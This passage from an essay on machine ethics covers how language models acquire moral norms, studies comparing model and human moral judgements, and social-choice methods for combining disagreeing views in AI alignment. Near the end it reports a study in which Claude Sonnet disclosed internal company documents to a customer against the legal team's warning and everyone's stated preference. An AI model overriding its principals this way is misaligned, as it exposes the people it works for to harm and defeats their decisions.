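Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, accept that a model like Delphi might estimate how the people behind its data would judge a situation, but deny that this amounts to a system of ethics. They think it is a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which can be estimated by averaging people's guesses. In a contest Francis Galton reported on in 1907, the average guess came very close to the true weight. Averaging works there because the ox has a weight and people's errors tend to cancel out. Prejudice against Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe, and a model that learned from verdicts collected there could inherit it.

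Talat and colleagues also argue that Delphi turns description into prescription. A survey can record that people disagree, but a machine that answers "it's wrong" to a new question is telling the user what to do. Moral views also change through argument. The crowd workers could defend their verdicts or take them back, but once the model has been trained on them, the workers have no control over how they are used and the user has nobody to argue with, a situation Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

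In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that their aim is strictly descriptive and that prescriptive conclusions would need further arguments. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for general principles behind the considered judgements of many people. Rawls later added that theory must start from principles as well as from judgements, since principles of justice must sometimes correct widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues agree that a model that learns only from people's judgements will pick up shared prejudices. They included one of their datasets partly to reduce racism and sexism in Delphi's answers.

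That reply is a better defence of the dataset than of the website. A person who types in her own situation and reads "it's wrong" has received a verdict, whatever the researchers intended, although the site did warn people not to use its answers as advice. Selecting data to reduce racism is also a prescriptive choice (and a good one). But "averaging" is not quite the right word for what the model does. It estimates a probability for each verdict, and people's disagreement survives in those probabilities until someone picks the most probable answer. If Delphi had instead replied that about 60% of its annotators would call something rude, it would have been a kind of opinion poll, and much of the objection would lapse. (How a machine should act when people disagree is a further problem.)

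It's also unclear whether Delphi describes social norms or personal views. One of its tasks was to say whether society in general agrees with a moral statement, but it learned the answers from rules that individual crowd workers had written. Those rules record personal views, which can differ from the social norm, as with the landlords asked about unmarried couples.

### How today's language models acquire norms

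A large language model is first trained to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word in a passage, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Much of what people write is about how to treat each other. When a nurse in a novel reads a patient's diary aloud to the family, a model that has learned that patients resent this will predict the next page better. Text contains plenty of the blame that Malle hoped robots could observe in films, but people write more about scandals than about ordinary decency. They also write from many different moral viewpoints, and at this stage the model can continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a nursing manual.

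To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

Suppose the woman with the care robot asks it to keep her missed dose secret. Answer A promises to do so unless she is in danger, and answer B says the robot will tell her daughter. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. The probability rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, adding ten points to both changes nothing, so we cannot tell from the scores whether both answers are bad. We also cannot tell whether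 73% of people firmly support A and 27% firmly support B, or everybody leans slightly towards A.

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This step can remove the raters' disagreement from the model's answers. If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer, the training's mathematical optimum favours A by odds of *e^((r_A − r_B)/β)* to 1, where *β* is the weight of the penalty. When A's score is higher by 1 and *β* is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, which matches the 73% of raters who preferred A. When *β* is 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives B, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it.

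Developers also use written principles. In "constitutional AI", a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts according to such principles. A model, rather than a person, then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons train the reward model. This brings back part of the top-down approach, since somebody at the company has to choose the principles. But a principle such as "respect people's privacy" doesn't specify whether a daughter counts as an outsider, so the model has to infer that from the text it was trained on.

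An LLM's norms therefore come from several groups: the people who wrote its training text, the raters a company paid to compare answers, and the company's own staff. The raters typically judge not only what a person in the situation should do but also how an assistant should reply, which includes being helpful and polite. In the source sense, social morality is certainly one of the grounds of an LLM's conduct. Researchers can measure how faithfully the process preserves the norms.

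### Clear cases and small changes to them

In an early comparison, Dillion and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did well because its training text contained very similar sentences. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios, sometimes only a single letter, so that the sentence looked much the same but had a different moral meaning. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets ten times. One of the models, Centaur, was a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on about ten million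 responses from psychology experiments.

The average ratings below are for the original and then the reworded scenario.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
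| Taking a shortcut / running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |

Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's average rating of a scenario by 2.20 points, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25.

The high correlations on the original scenarios show that a model can tell good from bad in familiar cases, but they hardly measure whether it can make finer moral distinctions. People's average ratings fall into two tight groups, one near 3 for the good deeds and one near −3 for the bad ones. A program that gave every good deed a 3 and every bad deed a −3 would therefore have a correlation of 0.99 with them.

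The reworded scenarios are flawed too, because many are so bizarre that they test careful reading as much as moral judgement. In one, an elderly mosquito is trying to catch a lift. All four models are also old, and current ones may not make the same mistakes. The method is still useful because it separates the wording of a case from its moral content, which the original scenarios don't do.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more than slogans. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published studies of how laypeople judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 decisions simulated by models. Legal textbooks teach that negligence depends more on weighing costs against benefits than on what others do. Laypeople put more weight on what others do, and so did the models. Models that had only memorised the textbooks would not have matched laypeople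 here, though these models may have learned the results from descriptions of the original studies.

### Trade-offs and disagreement

Agreement is weaker where people have to weigh one consideration against another. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models a choice between two patients who need the same kidney, and compared the answers with those of people in earlier studies. In one test, 289 people and several models compared eight types of patient, who differed in age (young or old), drinking (rare or frequent) and health (healthy or with cancer in remission). People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could favour an older patient if the younger one both drank frequently and had had cancer. Many models gave drinking the most weight. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health.

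In another test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Some models disagreed with most people even when the patients differed in only one of these ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependants. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their responses, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6.2% of theirs.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that when many people will consult a model, its repeated answers should be compared with the answers of many people. This may seem unfair, since a single person would presumably also keep giving the same answer. But if one model advised every hospital in a country, a view held by one person in six would almost vanish from the advice, whereas with human advisers some patients would still encounter it.

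When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did. In an interview for Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may flip coins to avoid responsibility for the choice. If so, overconfidence alone does not explain the difference. A chatbot has no comparable reason to avoid responsibility, because nobody will hold it to account for the patient who dies.

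Further training on human choices improved the models' verdicts. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. When the training data included coin flips, the models began to flip coins too, but they did not learn what makes people hesitate. Over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

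Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found a similar narrowing in judgements of what is reasonable. They asked 500 people for a number in each of 25 situations, such as how many weeks late a building project may run. They asked half the people for the reasonable number and half for the ideal one. They also asked 26 models for the reasonable number, twenty times each. Kevin Tobia had earlier found that what people call reasonable tends to lie between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. Social norms combine similar elements, so reasonableness is a good subject for comparing machines with social morality.

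Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement. In their statistical tests, however, the models' answers differed from people's in overall pattern on 23 of the 25 questions and in spread on 20, usually because the models' answers were more alike. For example, the models' answer to how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat was almost always 24 hours, which treats a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

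| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs here of a tilt towards governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to detect one. In some answers, though, the models may simply have been reporting the law. US immigration law generally allows the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The prompt asked for a "legally reasonable" amount, so this would be a fair way to answer. But most people evidently answered differently, so a machine that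 relies on statutes to judge what people expect of each other will sometimes be wrong.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.702 for white respondents and 0.686 for others. The differences were statistically significant, but Patel and colleagues computed significance from thousands of simulated pairings, enough to make even a trivial difference significant.

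### Predicting loyalty and choosing fairness

A model may correctly describe a social expectation but not act on it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Each prompt ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it.

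On average, the models said in more than 90% of cases that reporting was right and that they would report. They predicted that people would report in only about half of cases, and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. Their explanations changed in the same way. For example, when the culprit was the witness's best friend, o3-mini justified reporting a burglary by citing justice and the protection of property, but attributed people's silence to loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend.

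This need not be an inconsistency, as the researchers call it, because a person can expect most people to protect their friends and still decide that she would not. The wording also matters. The culprit is the friend of "someone", but the model has to answer whether "you" report what happened. On a literal reading, "you" refers to a bystander who owes the culprit no loyalty and so has no reason to keep quiet.

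The study also does not establish that the models' predictions about people are right. Four annotators judged a sample of 80 cases, and the predictions correlated well with their answers, but the annotators said whether someone *should* report the crime, not whether people would. To find out whether there is a social norm of loyalty, researchers would also have to ask whether people expect a friend to keep quiet and would blame her for speaking up.

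The result still matters to whether a machine could take part in a social practice. These models could describe a pattern of loyalty but barely adjusted their own choices to it, as a person following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense would. The researchers suspect that training after the text-prediction stage contributes to this, and comparisons between versions of the open model OLMo give some support. They also point out that always discounting loyalty suits some cultures better than others, because in many societies duties to family are among a person's most serious.

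### Competence or imitation

A model whose verdicts matched people's perfectly might have learned what makes actions right or wrong in people's eyes, or only which verdicts go with which descriptions. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current tests mostly cannot show which it has learned. They distinguish two problems. The moral value problem is to predict *P(j | q, π)*, the probability that people in a population *π* would give the judgement *j* on a question *q*. The moral norm problem is to reach a judgement with a justification that follows from applying a moral theory *T* to the morally relevant features of the case. By "norms" they mean the principles of a theory such as utilitarianism, not social norms.

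A model could solve either problem without solving the other. It might predict the majority's view of every kidney case without having an argument for any of those views, or argue flawlessly from a theory that most people reject. Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often test the first ability and draw conclusions about the second. For example, a questionnaire may show that a model gives weight to harm, but not whether its verdicts will match those of a utilitarian, who adds up harms across everyone affected, or a Kantian, who refuses to use one person merely as a means however much harm that would prevent.

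Julia Haas and colleagues drew a related distinction in *Nature* in 2026 between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them based on the considerations that make them appropriate. They warned that a model may only imitate moral reasoning, and that good performance alone does not rule this out.

In the kidney study, a decision tree, which is a simple program that checks facts about the two patients in a fixed order, predicted people's choices with 77.6% accuracy, slightly better than the best language model after training. The tree does not understand what it is to need a kidney, so matching people's verdicts this well is weak evidence of competence in anything else.

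Schröder and colleagues go further and give a reason to expect imitation. They argue that because models learn from sequences of text, they should do well on new text that resembles the old, but not on new cases whose meaning is similar. But a model that tracks the meaning of a story will usually predict its next sentence better than one that only matches words, so training on text can reward sensitivity to meaning. Children also begin by repeating "that's not fair" before they can say why. Whether a learner has got beyond repetition depends on what it can now do, and its training does not settle the question.

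Kierans and colleagues ask for more than competence in social morality requires. Most of the people in Hauser's trolley experiments could not justify their verdicts, let alone derive them from a theory, and a nurse can be kind and sensible without having heard of Kant. We expect her to notice what matters in a situation, give reasons that others can recognise, and change her mind when someone points out something she missed. A machine could have these abilities to varying degrees, and we can test for them.

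One approach is to change the wording and the moral content of cases independently. Schröder and colleagues kept the wording nearly constant and changed the content, which should change the verdict. An equally important test is to describe the same case in different words, or swap the order of the patients, which should not change the verdict. A model that passes both tests on cases too new to be in its training text is responding to something other than familiar phrases.

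Another test is whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that determine its answer. If the care robot says it will keep the secret because one missed dose is harmless, its decision should change when it is told that one missed dose is dangerous, but not when it is told that the tablets are blue. Kierans and colleagues recommend scoring the reasoning separately from the verdict, because a model can list the right considerations and then give a verdict that doesn't depend on them. Hesitation can also serve as evidence, provided that the model hesitates over the cases people find hard, and not just as often as people do.

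The most informative test for social morality might use norms that no model has read about. Researchers could describe an invented community with its own rules about secrets. For example, everyone on a patient's street might be entitled to know about her illness unless she hangs a cloth on her door. The researchers could show the model a few examples of whom members blame and excuse, then ask about cases the examples don't cover, such as when the wind has blown the cloth down. To predict what members would say, the model would have to work out the rule's purpose. It should also be able to identify any faults in the rule while still recognizing what the community expects.

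## Combining the norms of people who disagree

A society rarely has one norm on a contested matter. If a nursing home patient refuses her tablets and asks a robot not to tell anyone, the residents, their relatives and the nurses may each expect the robot to do something different. Designers who want the robot to follow the norms of the people around it need a way to combine these views into one decision. Social choice theory is the study of such methods, and it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in 1785.

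### Three decisions before any vote

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who leave an AI's ethics to society still have to take a moral position, because they must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to merge them (aggregation).

Baum illustrates standing, or whose views count, with a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel. People outside the car get no say, though they would benefit if it drove more slowly and used less energy. Children are another hard case. They can't vote, but about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

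People's norms are difficult to measure because people are inconsistent. An environmentalist may drive fast while believing that people should drive slowly. A self-driving car that copies her driving will go fast, while one that follows her stated opinion will go slowly, and either could be following her "true" view.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how combining people's norms can go wrong. Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. In effect, people could vote as often as they liked. Baum thinks one vote each might have worked better, though it can let the majority override minorities. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that equal votes may be wrong when a decision affects people unequally, as the woman who refuses her tablets has more at stake than a cousin who is just curious.

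A machine can't make these decisions for the designers, because any procedure for settling who votes needs voters of its own. American women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) similarly argues that merging people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, where they are often harder to see. This is right, but moving the choices can still be worthwhile, because a designer who gives every resident a vote has much less control over what the robot does than one who decides that it will always tell the family. Seth Baum concedes that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views. Social choice also gives powerful people something to manipulate, and Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers extreme cases in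 which they change the population itself, through fertility policy or genocide.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to measure what the public wants from machines. Its website showed each visitor 13 accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everyone, and asked which of two outcomes was preferable. In one, the car's brakes fail, and it can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The accidents varied in nine ways: species, number of victims, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

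The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old. Since one side always died, this means people chose the young about three times in four.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and found three clusters:

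- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people.

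There are several reasons not to program these results into a car. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the preferences are also hard to defend. People tended to spare executives over homeless people, and the preference for high status was stronger in more unequal countries. Germany's official rules for self-driving cars, proposed in 2017, prohibit any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues use the data more modestly, to forecast how people will react. They say governments should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but not that governments must follow the public on this.

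The site also gave visitors no way to express the common-sense view that age should not matter. Visitors who held this view had to choose a side for some other reason. If many did this, their choices would bring the 49-point difference closer to zero, and their principled objection would look like a weak preference for the young.

Kierans and colleagues class the experiment as descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe and prefer. But it's doubtful that the answers reveal a social norm, because hardly anyone has ever praised or blamed a driver for choosing between a pensioner and a child.

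The accidents are also artificial because everyone's fate is certain. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either one unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. Most people may favour saving the greater number, but the robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last and may well be wrong. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give its forecasts less weight, but a survey in which every outcome is certain gives no reason to do so.

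### An election inside the car

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the same website's data into a working decision procedure. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. The system learns a model of each person's preferences from features such as the number of victims and their ages, so that it can predict her choice in accidents she never saw.
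3. It combines these models into a single model of society.
4. When an accident is unavoidable and the law doesn't settle what to do, the system uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

The combined model gives each outcome a typical score and represents disagreement as random variation around that score. If one outcome's typical score is 1 higher than another's, about 84% of the imagined voters prefer it. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in such a model the outcome with the highest typical score wins, or at least ties, under all the common voting rules, so the car can pick it without holding an election. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reaches the same choice when "better" means preferred by a majority.

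The voting rules agree because the model represents the voters as if they were all noisy copies of one person, so their agreement doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant. Real groups can disagree in ways that no single set of scores can represent, so much of the disagreement is lost in the third step, before any voting. The designers also choose which features the models can use. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Before a content moderator can judge whether to remove it, someone has to decide that its historical importance, the child's nudity and the privacy of a woman who is still alive are all relevant.

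### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose equal numbers of residents, nurses and relatives at a nursing home vote on whether to tell the doctor, the family or nobody when a resident refuses tablets. The residents want nobody to be told, but would trust a doctor with the information before their families. The nurses want the doctor to be told, but would rather the family knew than nobody. The relatives want to be told first, but would rather nobody knew than have the doctor told without their knowledge.

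| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Keep the secret | Tell the doctor | Tell the family |
| Nurses | Tell the doctor | Tell the family | Keep the secret |
| Relatives | Tell the family | Keep the secret | Tell the doctor |

Two of the three groups prefer keeping the secret to telling the doctor, two prefer telling the doctor to telling the family, and two prefer telling the family to keeping the secret. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each group's own ranking is consistent, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. If the home votes on two of the rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third will win, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the result.

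Circles are not inevitable. If each group were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce one. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. With at least three options and two voters, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets all four of these conditions:

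1. It produces a consistent ranking, with no circles, whatever rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No one person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting between pairs fails the first condition. Other methods avoid circles but fail one of the others.

The theorem doesn't rule out a fair decision between two options, where majority voting works well. It also doesn't apply if people's rankings are similar enough in structure. If the relatives in the nursing home preferred telling the doctor over total secrecy, telling the doctor would beat each of the other two rules by two groups to one. The three rules would then lie on a scale from less to more disclosure, with no group ranking the middle one last.

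Another way around this problem is to use more information than rankings. If the residents feel far more strongly than the nurses, the robot might give their preference more weight. Baum points out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's convictions. Some people also have values they refuse to trade for anything, and two such people can want opposite things.

People can also debate their disagreements. This avoids the limits of Arrow's theorem because they can change their rankings or think of a new option. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes 600 simulated debates in which pairs of language-model agents divided scarce resources among eight patients. In several cases, the final division met fairness criteria that neither agent's opening proposal had met. But the agents had no patients or relatives to answer to, and the researchers had chosen the criteria,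 so the result is weak evidence about disputes between real people.

### Reward models as ballot counters

In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that developers who train a language model on human comparisons are in effect running an election. According to the summary in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), training on pooled comparisons merges people's preferences by a Borda rule, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it.

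Suppose 100 people judge what the robot should do. Fifty-five rank keeping the secret first, telling the doctor second and telling the family last. The other 45 rank telling the doctor first, telling the family second and keeping the secret last. All 100 compare every pair of options equally often, and the developers pool the answers without recording who gave them. The last column below gives the reward-model scores that best fit these answers, with the score for keeping the secret set at 0.

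| Rule | Borda points | Share of comparisons won | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | 145 | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Keep the secret | 110 | 55% | 0 |
| Tell the family | 45 | 22.5% | −0.99 |

The columns agree because a Borda point is a won comparison. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, the number of wins it predicts for each rule equals the number that rule had, so a rule with more wins gets a higher score. The robot will therefore learn to tell the doctor, although most people prefer that it keep the secret. The reward model predicts that 63% of people would choose telling the doctor over keeping the secret, but only 45% do.

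Including the option of telling the family changes the outcome, even though nobody ranks it first. Without it, keeping the secret would beat telling the doctor by 55 to 45. The Borda count therefore fails Arrow's third condition, and whoever chooses which answers to compare has some power over the result. The outcome is not obviously bad, since nobody ranks telling the doctor last and 45 people rank secrecy last. A nursing home might well choose a Borda count for that reason, but in ordinary training nobody has made that choice.

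The example also shows why Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem can mislead. Keeping the secret beats telling the doctor 55% of the time, telling the doctor always beats telling the family, and keeping the secret beats telling the family 55% of the time. If all 100 people were noisy copies of one person, the last figure would be close to 100%. It is lower because the people form two groups with different priorities.

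### Keeping more than one answer

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues described three ways for an AI system to be pluralistic, which means reflecting a range of values without merging them into one. An *Overton* system, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a public finds acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers. A *steerable* system adopts the norms a user or community chooses. A *distributional* system gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

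Presenting the range of views suits a chatbot that gives advice. If the woman asks whether she should tell her daughter, the chatbot can explain what patients, nurses and relatives tend to think and why. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. A robot that has to act can't use this approach for long, because by the end of the evening it will either have told her daughter or not.

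A steerable robot can act only once someone has decided whose instructions it should follow. The woman would steer it towards secrecy and her daughter towards disclosure, which again raises the question of who has standing to decide. Letting each community choose its own norms raises the same problem on a larger scale, since a community in which sons decide for their mothers would steer the robot to follow the sons.

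Matching the distribution of opinion is useful for prediction, and it would preserve the minority views that nearly vanished from the models' kidney decisions. But it is an odd rule for action, because if 55% of people favoured secrecy, the robot would keep 55 of every 100 secrets and reveal the rest, and two women with identical requests could be treated differently by chance. Although a lottery can be a fair way to allocate a kidney when both patients have a claim to it, it is a poor way to decide whether to keep a confidence, since a patient who knows about the lottery cannot rely on the robot.

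People who disagree about the answer may still accept a procedure for reaching it, such as a residents' committee whose decisions can be appealed to the doctor. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts that agreement on a procedure may sometimes be enough for a system to count as aligned, but argues that a fair procedure does not remove other sources of misalignment. For example, the committee may agree on a rule that the robot then applies badly.

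### Whether one system can be fair to everyone

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mission Impossible* that no system can be universally aligned, meaning that it takes only actions that all groups find acceptable. They assume that each group's judgements are consistent, that groups sometimes disagree about whether an action is acceptable, and that the system is not allowed to refuse to act.

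The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. Residents and relatives may disagree about whether to tell the family but both accept a second reminder in an hour. The proof works only if there are situations in which the groups have no acceptable action in common, which surely exist but are rarer than disagreements.

Habib and colleagues also consider degrees of acceptance. Suppose each group values its favourite action at 1 and every other action at 0.2, and needs an average of at least 0.5 to be satisfied. If the system divides its actions equally between two groups' favourites, each group gets an average of 0.6. With three groups, the average falls to about 0.47 and no group is satisfied. This result depends on each group disliking everything except its own favourite. If all three groups valued telling the doctor at 0.6, a system that always did so would satisfy them all.

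*Unified AI Alignment Is Impossible* (Henselmans, Libert et al., 2026) argues that fair alignment to several parties in one system is "impossible as such", and connects this limit to a paradox that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. For example, a robot might have one sleeping pill left to give to Ruth or Ida. Ruth disapproves of sleeping pills and wants nobody to take it, but would rather take it herself than let Ida have it. Ida would most like Ruth to take it, because Ruth's pacing keeps the corridor awake, but would rather take it herself than leave it unused. If each woman has the final say over what she takes, nobody taking the pill ranks above Ruth taking it, and Ida taking it ranks above nobody taking it. But both women prefer Ruth taking it to Ida taking it, so every option ranks below another. A robot therefore can't always respect people's rights over their own lives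 as well as their unanimous preferences.

The best reply is that people can share norms without sharing preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards that people could agree on despite their different values. Ruth and Ida can both accept the rule that each resident decides about her own medicine, even though it lets Ida take the pill and both would rather Ruth took it. They could also make a deal in which Ruth takes it so that Ida won't. Likewise, the daughter may want to know her mother's secret tonight and still support a rule of confidentiality, because one day she will be a patient herself. Social morality has always worked like this, as people with very different ideals keep the same promises and confidences. (Whether such agreement makes a rule right is a separate matter.)

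Where people can't agree and the decision hardly affects anyone else, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that each party can use its own system. For example, two households can give their robots opposite rules about tidying up. This does not help when a mother and daughter disagree about one secret, so the reply works best where people already share a rule or can negotiate one. In many of the hardest cases, they have no shared rule and can't negotiate one.

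A machine may not act on a norm even when everyone agrees on it. Libert and colleagues tested nine language models in three simulated jobs, including versions in which everyone affected preferred the same option and every relevant authority permitted it. Some models still chose the other option. Claude Sonnet, for example, chose to tell a customer about a company's data policy from its internal documents, even though the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. In versions where the right choice was debatable, rewording a case without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model chose an option by up to 99 percentage points. If a nursing home negotiated a rule that everyone accepted, a robot running on such a model might still follow it for one resident and break it for another who phrased the same request differently.

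## Whether social acceptance can justify a machine's principles

A nursing home might agree on one rule about refused tablets and buy a robot that follows it for every resident. The rule would come from social morality, but the agreement might not make it right for the robot to follow it. Two cases from the community where grown sons decide about their mothers' treatment show why. Everyone there expects a carer to tell the son when his mother refuses her tablets. If a mother asks a robot to keep her refusal secret, the robot has to either do so or tell her son. Nurses there face the same choice, and one who thinks the custom unjust keeps a mother's secret and is blamed by her colleagues.

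### The missing premise

In its simplest form, the argument from acceptance has one premise:

1. This society accepts norm N.
2. Therefore, the machine ought to follow N.

The fact that people accept a principle does not show that a machine ought to follow it. An anthropologist could record what people think and do without approving of any of it. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality passed from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make the same objection to designers who derive a machine's values from observed behaviour. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's formulation, that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a "relevantly" normative conclusion. The qualification excludes arguments like one that Arthur Prior published in 1960. From the fact that tea-drinking is common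 in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, but it gives nobody a reason to shoot New Zealanders.

A second premise makes the argument about machines valid:

1. This society accepts norm N.
2. Machines ought to follow the norms that the society around them accepts.
3. Therefore, the machine ought to follow N.

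Kim and colleagues consider a premise of this kind, that "machines ought to have our values no matter what", and grant that it closes the is-ought gap. But the premise then needs its own justification, which more facts about what people accept cannot provide. The is-ought problem therefore refutes only designers who leave the premise out. Anyone willing to state it can try to defend it in several ways.

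### If acceptance makes a norm right

According to the simplest form of moral relativism, what is right in a society is whatever its norms require. On this view, the robot ought to tell the son. The nurse acts wrongly, and even if her view later prevails, she will have been wrong at the time.

Many philosophers take these results to refute relativism, but relativists have replies. The nurse can argue that the custom conflicts with other norms her community accepts, such as honouring one's mother. David Wong, a relativist, denies in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that every accepted morality is adequate. He holds that a morality must make cooperation possible, and that people's reasons for following it must not depend crucially on falsehoods. If the custom rests on a belief that women cannot understand medicine, it fails the second requirement. This relativism is more plausible, but it no longer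 supports the second premise, because it does not treat acceptance alone as enough.

It is also unclear which society's acceptance counts. A German company might build the robot, train it on mostly American text and sell it to the sons, while the nurse belongs to a profession with international codes. Relativism also does not require the company to respect local custom. If people in Germany condemn helping sons to overrule their mothers, a relativist could conclude that a German company ought not to sell the robot.

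### Expectations and predictability

A more modest premise is that people plan their lives around accepted norms and that it is wrong to let those people down. Kim and colleagues point out that in some places, drivers on a main road expect cars from side streets to push in, and make room for them. Elsewhere, nobody expects it, and a car that pushes in may cause a crash. A self-driving car should therefore behave differently in the two places. Its principle, roughly to do the most good by permissible means, stays the same, and accepted norms are among the facts to which that principle applies.

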